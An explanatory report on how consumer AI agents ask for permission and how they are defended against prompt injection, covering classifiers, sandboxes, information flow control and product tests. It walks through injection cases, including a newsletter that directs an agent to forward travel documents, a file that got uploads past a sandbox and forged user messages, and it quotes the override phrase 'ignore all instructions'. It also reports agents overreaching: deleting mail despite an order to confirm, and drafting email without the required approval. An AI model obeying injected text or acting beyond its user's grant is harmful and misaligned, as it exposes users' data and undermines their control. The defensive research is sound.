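# How users respond to security warnings and permission prompts in consumer AI agents

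## What is a consumer AI agent, and what does it ask its user to approve?

A consumer AI agent is a product in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) takes actions on a person's accounts or devices, beyond answering questions. It may delete mail, fill in a web form, order dinner or pay a bill. Some of these steps cost money or are hard to undo, so makers have their agents ask for the user's approval before certain actions. Makers also limit agents in other ways, for instance by running them on a separate computer in the cloud, but part of the protection depends on whether users see the question, how they understand it and which button they press.

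### The parts of an agent

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a language model with ordinary software that can call and run external tools. A tool is a single operation that a service offers, such as reading an email, transferring funds, or deleting a file. The model only produces a request to use a tool, including details such as which message or folder, and the software carries it out. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model picks the next step. This loop runs until the task is finished or the agent stops to ask for the user's input.

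Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to services. The agent's software requests a list of tools from each service and later calls the ones the model has selected (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Large platform companies write some of these tools and independent developers write others. No central authority checks that a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does.

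An agent's tools act on the user's accounts, such as mail, calendar, cloud files and a payment card. Most agents also have memory. In *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese announcement of an agent called Dots, OpenAI promises that the agent will learn its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together. Saved files and logged-in browser sessions also serve as memory. Grok Bot, the agent of Elon Musk's company xAI, keeps both on a cloud computer, so a login made for one task is still there for the next. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns that all of a user's bots share that computer.

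### The main kinds

The simplest kind of consumer AI agent is a chatbot with access to the user's accounts. The user types into a chat window, and the model uses the tools of a mail or calendar service. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both offer this.

A browser agent works on web pages designed for people. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* describes an early one that repeatedly looked at a screenshot, reasoned about the next step, and clicked, scrolled or typed. It turned to the user for sensitive steps such as entering login details. A "buy" button is clicked like any other, so the software has to work out from the page which clicks to ask the user about. ChatGPT now has a browser in the cloud and another inside its desktop app, according to OpenAI's index of help pages, *ChatGPT*.

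Desktop agents work with the files and programs on a person's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for example, reads and changes files in folders the user gives it access to. Phone agents work with the apps and data on a phone, and some are part of the operating system. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed agents announced in 2024 and 2025, two of which already had phone versions.

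The products of late 2026 combine these kinds. A Dot works in a browser on its own cloud machine, and OpenAI's plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its most expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus, and Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reported that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Meta's Muse, which became public in September, sends emails and books travel. Paul's *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (2026) noted that people inside Meta had worried about how it handles its access. On 17 November Google released a Task mode for its Gemini assistant, free in six countries. It draws on a user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments,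 Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

Few people yet use agents for the errands that companies advertise. Uber's finance chief told analysts that outside agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). Ordering a ride by hand takes a median of 50 seconds, which may explain the low use.

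### An inbox and a ride to the airport

Suppose a woman with a flight on Friday tells her agent to clear the newsletters out of her inbox and book her a car to the airport. Four things may raise the question of permission with her, at different times.

The earliest approval is the connection grant, the one-time consent that links an agent to an account, folder or device. The user may have given it weeks before the task, when she connected her mail. Her mail provider shows a screen listing the services and permissions the agent requests, such as reading, sending and deleting messages. Granting only some of them may not work. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who get an error after leaving out some of the Google permissions to try again and choose "Select all". She cannot see any particular action at this point because no task exists yet. OpenAI's *Managing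 app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing a permission in ChatGPT later does not revoke access she has already granted; she has to disconnect the account.

The user may next set a standing rule in the settings, which is an advance instruction to allow, ask about or never permit a kind of action. On Grok Bot, she would describe the action in plain words, such as "delete email", and choose "Ask first" or "Allow automatically". She sees her own wording but not which future actions the software will count as falling under it. She will learn whether archiving a message or emptying the spam folder counts as "deleting email" only when the agent does it.

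She sends her request and sees no prompts for a while. The agent searches the mailbox, opens and sorts messages, and reads the flight confirmation to find the departure time. On Grok Bot, a model called an automatic reviewer checks each step and decides in the user's place whether the action may run or must go to the user. xAI states that most actions run on their own. Some products let her follow the work as it happens. Dots, for example, have an activity view where a user can watch and redirect the work, though she has to open it.

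When the agent is ready to delete 200 newsletters, it stops and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one particular action. On Grok Bot, the prompt is a card in the chat that shows the proposed operation and its inputs. The card may include a security warning, a notice that something may be unsafe, whether or not the user has to make a decision. "This can't be undone" is one of xAI's standard wordings. Warnings and prompts often appear together but have different purposes, and Cheng and colleagues list an indicator of risk and the user's permission to proceed as two distinct features of a design. A warning may also appear without a prompt, for instance beside a setting that would let the agent do everything without asking.

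The agent shows a second prompt for the ride, with a pickup time, a destination and a fare. She can judge nearly everything that matters at a glance. If she presses "Always allow" on a Grok Bot card, the bot books the ride and saves a rule that lets it take similar actions without asking, so one tap approves this ride and an unknown number of later ones. If the card offers only "Allow", or she picks "Allow once", her approval covers only this ride.

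### Overreach and hijacking

The same errand can go wrong in two ways that a prompt is meant to catch. Among the newsletters, the agent finds a dozen airline messages that look like bulk mail and proposes to delete them too, including the booking confirmation. Or it books the car and then proposes to send her itinerary to her sister. These actions are overreach, which means the agent goes beyond the task she gave it, through an error or a guess about what she would like, without any attacker being involved. Overreach can also happen without a prompt. Yan opens with a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her real mail although she had told it to confirm before acting.

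In the other case, a stranger has sent her a newsletter containing a passage that tells the agent to forward her travel documents to an outside address. The agent has to read newsletters to sort them. If it mistakes the passage for an instruction, this is prompt injection, in which an agent takes text placed in a page, message or file for instructions. An agent that then follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's is a hijacked agent. Security researchers measure an agent's exposure by its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

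An agent's overreach and an attack can look alike on the approval card. Sending an itinerary to a sister and sending travel documents to a thief both appear as an email with a recipient and an attachment. An agent that overreaches is likely to propose something loosely related to the task, and any harm is accidental. An attacker picks an action that benefits the attacker and can choose one that looks routine just before a flight. People who catch an agent's overreach may therefore miss an attack, so a study of one danger gives only limited evidence about the other. In AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, an outside attacker introduces the extra actions. Yan borrowed its distinction between assigned and additional actions for a study of ordinary users, but had the simulated agent start the extra actions itself.

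### Why an agent's question is harder than a phone app's

A phone app requests access to resources, such as the camera, from a short list that the phone's maker defined in advance. Users may answer carelessly, but they know what a camera is. An AI agent's requests for approval don't come from a fixed list. Michael and Roesner point out that agents are nondeterministic, so the same user request can lead to different steps on different occasions, and that the range of possible actions is open-ended. Neither the user nor the agent's maker can work out in advance what the agent will propose.

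There is also no single right answer for everybody. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product with a built-in rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would still let the agent send the details of someone who never wants to share them. A maker cannot settle such cases for all its customers, which is a fair argument for asking them, but it also means that they have to think about their answer.

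The wording is also a difficulty because developers give tools technical names. A name like "update thread" (an invented example) could mean archiving a conversation or erasing it. Yan tested how well a language model could identify a tool's consequences in terms people recognise, such as spending, sending and deleting. Three people first labelled 120 tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and their labels agreed closely. On 100 tools that weren't used to tune its instructions, the model matched the people's main label for 90 percent of tools but their full set of labels for only 69 percent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on an everyday mixture. Keyword matching did worse than the model, so the verb in a tool's name is a poor guide to its consequences. Nobody ran the tools to see what they did, so even the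 human labels reflect only how the tools are described.

A product can replace the tool name on the card with a plain sentence, but that sentence may still mislead the user. An agent receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text, and the model proposes the action on the card after reading material from strangers. A dishonest tool can also hide what it does behind a harmless description. The request for approval may therefore result from an attack, and even a user who reads the card carefully may be reading something the attacker helped to shape. xAI has its automatic reviewer treat text from an email or web page as not part of the user's request, but users get less help making that distinction themselves. xAI describes a card that shows the operation and its inputs, and OpenAI describes one that shows the app and the proposed action. Neither description includes the passage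 that led the agent to propose the action.

### Noticing, understanding and deciding

When the woman taps "Allow" on a bad action, several different things may have failed, and each would need a different repair.

Users may not notice a prompt or the warning on it, because agents work in the background while their users are elsewhere. Products differ in what they do when the user doesn't respond. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a scheduled ChatGPT task pauses until the user reviews the action. A Grok Bot card that comes from background work expires after 30 minutes, and the action isn't taken. Users may also look straight at a warning and fail to take it in because they have seen it so often. Psychologists call this drop in attention habituation.

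A user understands the prompt if she can say what will happen when she agrees: which messages will be deleted, whether she can recover them, and who will receive the attachment. She might read "This can't be undone" and believe it, but still not realise that her booking confirmation is among the 200 messages. A researcher who asks only whether people remember the warning would miss this misunderstanding.

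Another question is whether the user's decision serves her own interests. Even if she sees and understands a prompt, she may approve it because of approval fatigue, where people scrutinise prompts less and less because there are too many. She may also approve an action she never requested because she likes it. Yan cautions that a user's preference is not the same as authorisation under the task, and this distinction also matters when scoring experiments. A study that counts every approved extra as a failure measures whether users kept to their original request. That is close to measuring their interests when the extra is a payment to a stranger, but much less so when it is an itinerary sent to the user's sister. Denials are also hard to score, because a user who denies everything is safe from any hijacked agent that has to ask, even if she understood none of the prompts, but she also gets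 no ride to the airport.

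## How are agents that act on accounts and devices secured?

Several defences could stop the agent from obeying the newsletter that tells it to forward the woman's travel documents to an outside address. Some are probabilistic. They use a language model, or a smaller program trained on examples, to recognise an attack, which makes it less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Others are deterministic. They use ordinary software to apply a fixed rule, so persuasive wording in the newsletter has no effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use both kinds in their products, and all three concede that some attacks may still succeed.

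### Training the model and scanning what it reads

The first defence against the passage is the model's training. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of its browser agent's full release, reports a test with attacks from professional red-teamers, people paid to break a system. With no other safeguard running, 17.6 percent of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.8 percent succeeded against the later Opus 5.

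Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a different benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.7 about 0.1 percent of the time with one try and about 5 to 6 percent of the time when they could adapt over 100 tries.

Training an agent does little when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt for the company's coding agent. Hidden among its setup steps was an instruction to send out cloud credentials. The colleague ran the prompt, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's model-level defences are based on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction.

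Makers also scan what the agent reads. Anthropic uses detectors called probes to look for injected instructions in whatever a tool returns, such as the body of an email. When a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the text with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. In the red-teamers' test, the November 2025 probes only reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. With the current probes and a second classifier that compares each action with the user's request, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. Those figures are for both safeguards together, so they don't show how much the probes contribute.

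Google's browser agent has a similar scanner. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page while the planning model works and blocks actions based on content it has flagged. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

OpenAI is less confident in scanning. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half of the time in testing. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

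### Limiting what the agent can reach

If the passage gets past both the model and the scanner, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. The simplest limit is a list of forbidden sites. Anthropic's first browser pilot, in August 2025, blocked financial, adult and pirated content by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. Google's design instead admits only sites relevant to the task, so an advertisement from an unrelated site doesn't reach the model. A gating function with no access to web content sorts the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The first version in Chrome tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type. Such limits can keep an agent hijacked on a recipe site from reaching a bank account. They don't help against the newsletter, because the woman asked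 the agent to work in her mailbox.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment where the agent's code runs. Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, where code can see only the folders the user selects. Each folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. Anthropic chose a hard boundary because it didn't expect a typical office worker to judge technical commands as a programmer might. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, but any startup failure then made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out and continued to run code inside. A hijacked agent can still damage whatever the user puts in the selected folders, and the user bears that risk.

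Makers also keep passwords away from the model. Cowork leaves them in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a temporary token with reduced rights. Chrome asks the user before it signs in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore can't get the password directly from it, but could still use it to forward the woman's messages, because she has already connected her mail and forwarding needs no password.

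Sandboxes have the same gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. Anthropic learned of a similar problem in Cowork, where hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it had to permit connections to Anthropic. The company fixed the flaw and now assumes that allowing an agent to reach an address allows it to do everything it can do there.

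### Checking what is about to leave

An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent, such as an email, and an action that can do harm, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI looks for this combination. Its Safe Url safeguard is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to transmit something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and has the agent try another way.

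An agent can leak data just by opening a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can get an agent to open a web address with private text added to it, and then read that text in the site's logs. To prevent this, OpenAI compares the exact address with an index of public pages, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. The agent may open an address that is already in the index, because it is unlikely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list would cause so many false alarms that people might learn to click through them. The address check covers only leaks through the address, so a page that passes may still contain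 harmful instructions.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting for users who want stricter limits. The setting disables agent mode and deep research, restricts ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages, and, on personal accounts, blocks changes through connected apps when those changes conflict with its protections. The newsletter's passage could still reach the model and distort an answer, but the setting would block most ways of sending the documents out. It would also prevent the woman from using agent mode for her errand.

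OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* describes a label for features with risks, most commonly prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties and tells users to turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them.

### Separating the part that plans from the part that reads

In Chrome, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, also checks each proposed action before it runs and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker's page can't give it instructions directly. Google says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. However, the critic still relies on a model's judgement, which CaMeL was designed to avoid.

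The underlying idea appeared earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Its answers go into named containers, so the privileged model can issue the instruction "display summary 1" without reading the summary.

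CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a program and a set of rules. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example much like the following. Suppose the woman asks her agent to send her arrival time to her hotel, whose email address is in the booking confirmation.

1. The privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the confirmation, extract an email address from it, send the arrival time to that address.
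2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the confirmation and records that it came from an outside source.
3. The quarantined model reads the confirmation and returns an email address. The interpreter marks this address as derived from the confirmation, and therefore as untrusted.
4. Before anything is sent, the interpreter applies the rule for the email tool. If the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses, the message goes out. If not, the software blocks it or asks the user.

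The passage in the newsletter would fail earlier than this, because the program for the woman's original errand contains no step that sends an email, and nothing the quarantined model reads can add one. Researchers call the order of the steps the control flow, and the values that pass between them the data flow. On its own, the two-model split protects the control flow but not the data flow. An attacker who tampers with the confirmation could still get the quarantined model to return his own address instead of the hotel's. CaMeL closes this gap by tagging every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

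None of these steps requires a model to recognise an attack. Even if an attack fools the quarantined model, that model can only fill in a value. Ordinary software attaches the tag and compares it with the rule. The guarantee holds only if the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and somebody has written the right rule for each tool. *SPA* (2026) says that designs using such detailed tags offer guarantees only as good as their individual tool policies.

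### Information flow control

CaMeL uses information flow control, a family of methods that computer scientists developed in the 1970s. The software labels every piece of data and applies fixed rules about where data with each label may go. Integrity labels record whether the source is trusted, and confidentiality labels record who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result takes on the restrictions of both.

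Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the combination of two labels. Then T ⊔ U = U, so a single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. For confidentiality, the permitted readers of a combination are the people who may read both parts. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of the two:

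{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Two rules cover most practical cases. The first allows the agent to take a consequential action only if it made the decision in a trusted context, meaning that no untrusted data has entered it. The second allows the agent to send data if every recipient is already permitted to read it. Tools that send data out need to satisfy only one of these rules. Once the woman's agent has read the newsletter, its context is untrusted, so the first rule no longer allows it to send her documents anywhere. The second rule would still allow it to send them to the airline, if the airline is permitted to read them, but not to the stranger. A harmless newsletter would have the same effect, because the software checks only the labels.

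Microsoft researchers have built this into a research system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES puts untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass along unread, which keeps the model's context trusted. If the model reads a variable, it loses permission for some later actions. On AgentDojo, the prompt injection test that Yan drew on, FIDES with appropriate rules stopped every attack. Practical attacks got through when the researchers switched the rules off, so hiding the text wasn't enough without also checking each action.

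### What the guarantees cost

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading untrusted text. If a user asks her agent to do whatever is due on her to-do list, the agent has to read the list first, and other people may have written parts of it. CaMeL can't handle such tasks because it fixes its plan in advance. FIDES can, but it may then have to block the resulting actions or refer them to the user. According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier studies found that defenses like these reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

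They also argue that this comparison is unfair to the secure designs. An agent without such rules would in practice have to ask before every consequential action, so they counted approval requests as well as completed tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that always asked needed 48.2 approvals on average over the tasks it completed. Adding labels and rules reduced this to 32.4 at the same completion rate, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their design, PRUDENTIA, gives the planning model the rules so that it can account for them in its plans. It finished 59.1 percent of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for the agent that always asked.

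PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text instead of an action. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve each step. But if the email contains malicious instructions, that one endorsement approves all ten steps.

Isolation has greater drawbacks for agents that work by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write instructions for every contingency before it saw anything, such as a cookie banner appearing, the browser already being open or a click failing. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps but could still influence which branch the agent took, for instance by placing a fake cookie banner in an advertisement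 that led to a malicious site. Rules like the one for the email tool are hard to write for these agents because a click has no fixed meaning.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes software that recovers much of the lost ability. It starts with the whole screen masked and uncovers only regions that outsiders can't alter, such as menus and toolbars, so the planner can see where it is. On one set of attack tests, the agent completed 86.2 percent of tasks, against 18.5 percent for the design of Foerster and colleagues with the same model, and no attack succeeded. Most of the user's work comes beforehand, when she has to draw up a list of trusted sites and contacts once. The system also asks her to clarify vague requests.

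The CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such policies hard himself and is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about them. The product's maker could write the policies instead, but they may not suit every user. Michael and Roesner note that CaMeL and FIDES both build in the same policies for everyone. CaMeL also checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action, so a long task may run almost to the end before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues have built an extension that checks the whole plan against some of the policies before the task starts.

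### What is left for the user to confirm

The last layer of protection is the user, whom Chrome's agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. Ordinary software identifies these sites by checking them against a list. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. Forwarding a travel document means sending a message, so the woman's protection depends partly on the software detecting that the agent is about to send one.

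Claude in Chrome no longer needs the user's approval for every action. Its action classifier allows actions it classifies as safe and in line with the request, although users can go back to approving actions themselves. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns that the agent "carries inherent risks" and lists prompt injection as the biggest.

The research designs rely on the user more than their results suggest. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but they tested without human participants and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action the software referred for review. They acknowledge the risk of approval fatigue and leave the design of the prompts to future work, suggesting that prompts could show where the data came from and whether it is trusted. Their guarantees also don't cover overreach, such as an agent deleting a booking confirmation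 by mistake, because the action may comply with every information-flow rule. They therefore accept that flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

### Did the user authorise it?

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) dispute the assumption behind most of these defences that an attack is an instruction hidden in data. Agents often have to act on what other people write. For example, an email may say that the head of department has approved a travel refund. That sentence contains no suspicious command, but it matters whether it is true. Software that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits its setting's norms about who sends what about whom, to whom, and on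 what authority. For an agent, the authority is whatever the user has delegated.

One study tested whether two of Meta's prompt-injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could distinguish between 8,400 emails in matched pairs that differed in a single clause. In one pair, the first version contains a claim that company policy has pre-authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second contains only a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They received only the email, but whether a reply was legitimate depended on what the user had asked for. They were also trained to detect phrases like "ignore all instructions", which none of the emails contained. The test shows that such classifiers can lack the information they need, but it doesn't measure how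 well they catch cruder attacks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to two models that could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, the models should not have replied to any emails. Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 percent of the others. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, replied more often, to 88.2 and 85.1 percent. The claim of authority made little difference to either model, so most of the failures came from the models going beyond the user's request. On a separate set of 4,300 injection emails written by people, neither model sent anything.

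An attacking model that could revise its emails up to 15 times in each of three attempts got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the unrevised emails. The attacker most often forged an earlier message from the user. No attack got past Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's later browser test, but that test used different attacks and two additional safeguards, so the results don't contradict each other.

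The "always" in the title comes from a short proof. If two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval is genuine in one and forged by an attacker in the other, the agent must act with the same probability, p, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other. The proof doesn't show that such a pair always exists, because that depends on what the agent can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as agents gain independence.

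Clearer delegation reduced the errors in the other experiments. In one, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65 percent of cases. When the user had said in advance that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI compares detecting prompt injection to detecting lies, and concludes that agents should be secured like customer service staff. A company expects that customers will sometimes deceive its staff, so it caps the refunds staff can give. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who would go further and build agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks. They consider the added security worth the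 lost usefulness.

Seip and colleagues try to make more claims verifiable. When their agent finds a value in untrusted text, a component that hasn't seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be, and ordinary software compares the two. If the hotel's address in the confirmation matches the one in the woman's contacts, the agent may use it. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get an address of his choice accepted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend checking claims against independent records, so the disagreement is mainly about how many everyday claims have such records. If the woman's sister writes that the two of them agreed on the phone to share the itinerary, there is no record to check, and the agent can only guess, refuse or ask.

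## How do current products ask for permission, and what can users change?

Most consumer agents ask the user to decide doubtful cases and offer a few settings that control how often they ask. Michael and Roesner compared these settings with what researchers have proposed. They reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 (eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source program) and tried five products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork, and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. The review covers only systems that adapt their rules to the individual user, even if only by guessing them from the user's request, so it leaves out CaMeL and FIDES.

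### From a user's wish to a rule

Suppose a user wants her email agent to leave airline mail alone. She has to express this wish, the software has to turn it into a rule, and something has to check the agent's actions against that rule. Michael and Roesner call these steps specification, derivation and enforcement.

Users of IronCurtain, the open-source program in the survey, write their policy as an ordinary sentence. A language model translates the sentence into structured rules, and conventional software checks each action against them. The translation is the weak point, since the model might interpret "airline mail" as mail from the airlines but not from the agency that sold the ticket.

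In IsolateGPT, a research design modelled on phone permissions, she would instead choose from a fixed list such as "Always", "Once" and "Never" when the agent asks for permission. The software uses her choice exactly as she made it and applies it to later requests. This avoids translation errors, but the list may not include the option she wants.

Five systems use a model to predict a policy from the user's request and the surrounding context, rather than asking the user for one. For example, a request to clear out newsletters might produce a rule that permits only deleting newsletters. This requires no effort from the user but gives them the least control over the result.

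Other designs require more from users. Progent accepts rules in a set format and lets users pick one of three responses when the agent breaks a rule. AgentSpec lets them write their policy as a program. PRUDENTIA uses labels and endorsements to limit the number of approvals. Users can label some text, but usually not the tools or outside data.

The systems vary as much in how they enforce permissions as in how they specify them. Twelve use a fixed check or the user's own decision, which Michael and Roesner class as deterministic. Others have a second model judge each action, or have a model write new checking code for every request, as ShieldAgent does. Michael and Roesner don't count generated code as deterministic, because the model that writes it can make mistakes or follow an injected instruction. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) depends on functions that outside parties write for each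 service or website. An error in one can block legitimate access or let the agent reach something the user never allowed.

The researchers who built these systems mostly aim to limit the user's work, define policies precisely and enforce them deterministically. None of the 21 systems achieves all three aims, although Michael and Roesner think a system could. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only after the session ends. Another two learn from users' decisions but offer no way to correct what they have learned. If a user let the agent delete an airline's advertisement, such a system could apply that answer to mail she wants to keep.

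### Five products in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner set up each commercial agent with a new account. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the experiment and gave the desktop agents a folder. They then requested tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated them under each available setting, withdrew the permission and tried again. They did most of this in late May and early June 2026. They closely examined a few tasks at two companies, so their results can establish that a behaviour occurs but not how often.

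The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the step as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

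The action was harmless, since the researchers had requested the email and a draft stays in the mailbox until somebody sends or deletes it. Many users would probably welcome one fewer prompt. But under this setting the product was supposed to ask the user, and instead a model decided for her without telling her. She could prevent this only by blocking the tool, and she had no way to know which other steps the model might approve without asking.

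Claude Cowork asked before it read or deleted files in a folder, but once a user had agreed, she could not withdraw the permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but it was still in force if she reopened an old session from the app's history. The prompt for deleting files gave the impression that starting a new task would end the permission, but the old session kept it. Michael and Roesner also list Cowork among the systems that rely partly on the agent's own compliance. They couldn't inspect its internals, however, and Anthropic describes a virtual machine that contains only the selected folders, which suggests that at least this boundary is firm.

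ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode was among the more cautious. It asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance. It also refused outright to send an email whose text imitated a common prompt injection. Automatic checking made ChatGPT stricter than the user had chosen, but it made Claude more permissive.

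Agent mode, in the same product, had no permission settings for its remote browser. Users could not approve or deny individual actions, and the agent used Gmail there without the permission it would have needed in chat mode. A user could therefore see permission prompts about her email in chat mode and none in agent mode, although both modes can reach the same inbox. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode now prevents this by disabling agent mode altogether.

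Codex is a tool for programmers, but its design is relevant because users could see that they had a choice about whether to let the software decide for them. Automatic review was off by default, and users could switch it on or off at any time. The switch applied to every tool in the session, so users could not let the software decide about reading files while still deciding about sending data themselves.

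Michael and Roesner conclude that these products push users towards one of two extremes, answering many prompts or handing the decision to a model they can barely see or adjust. But the products did better than most of the research systems at letting users change a permission later.

Some newer designs give users more control. Claude in Chrome lets them choose between relying on its classifier and approving actions themselves. Grok Bot lets users set standing rules in their own words, which none of the five products in the walkthroughs allowed. The difficulty with "airline mail" applies to these rules too.

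### Narrow permissions and withdrawing them

The same problems appear across a larger set of products. Michael and Roesner summarise a review of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, published as an extended abstract at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Zhang and Wang found that permissions were too coarse and that options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive. They also found that the access that took effect in the system was broader than what users authorised in the interface.

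When a user tightens a permission in ChatGPT, the broader access they granted at Google stays in place. ChatGPT's own setting can still limit what the agent does, but it is then the only safeguard preventing the agent from accessing the rest of the mailbox.

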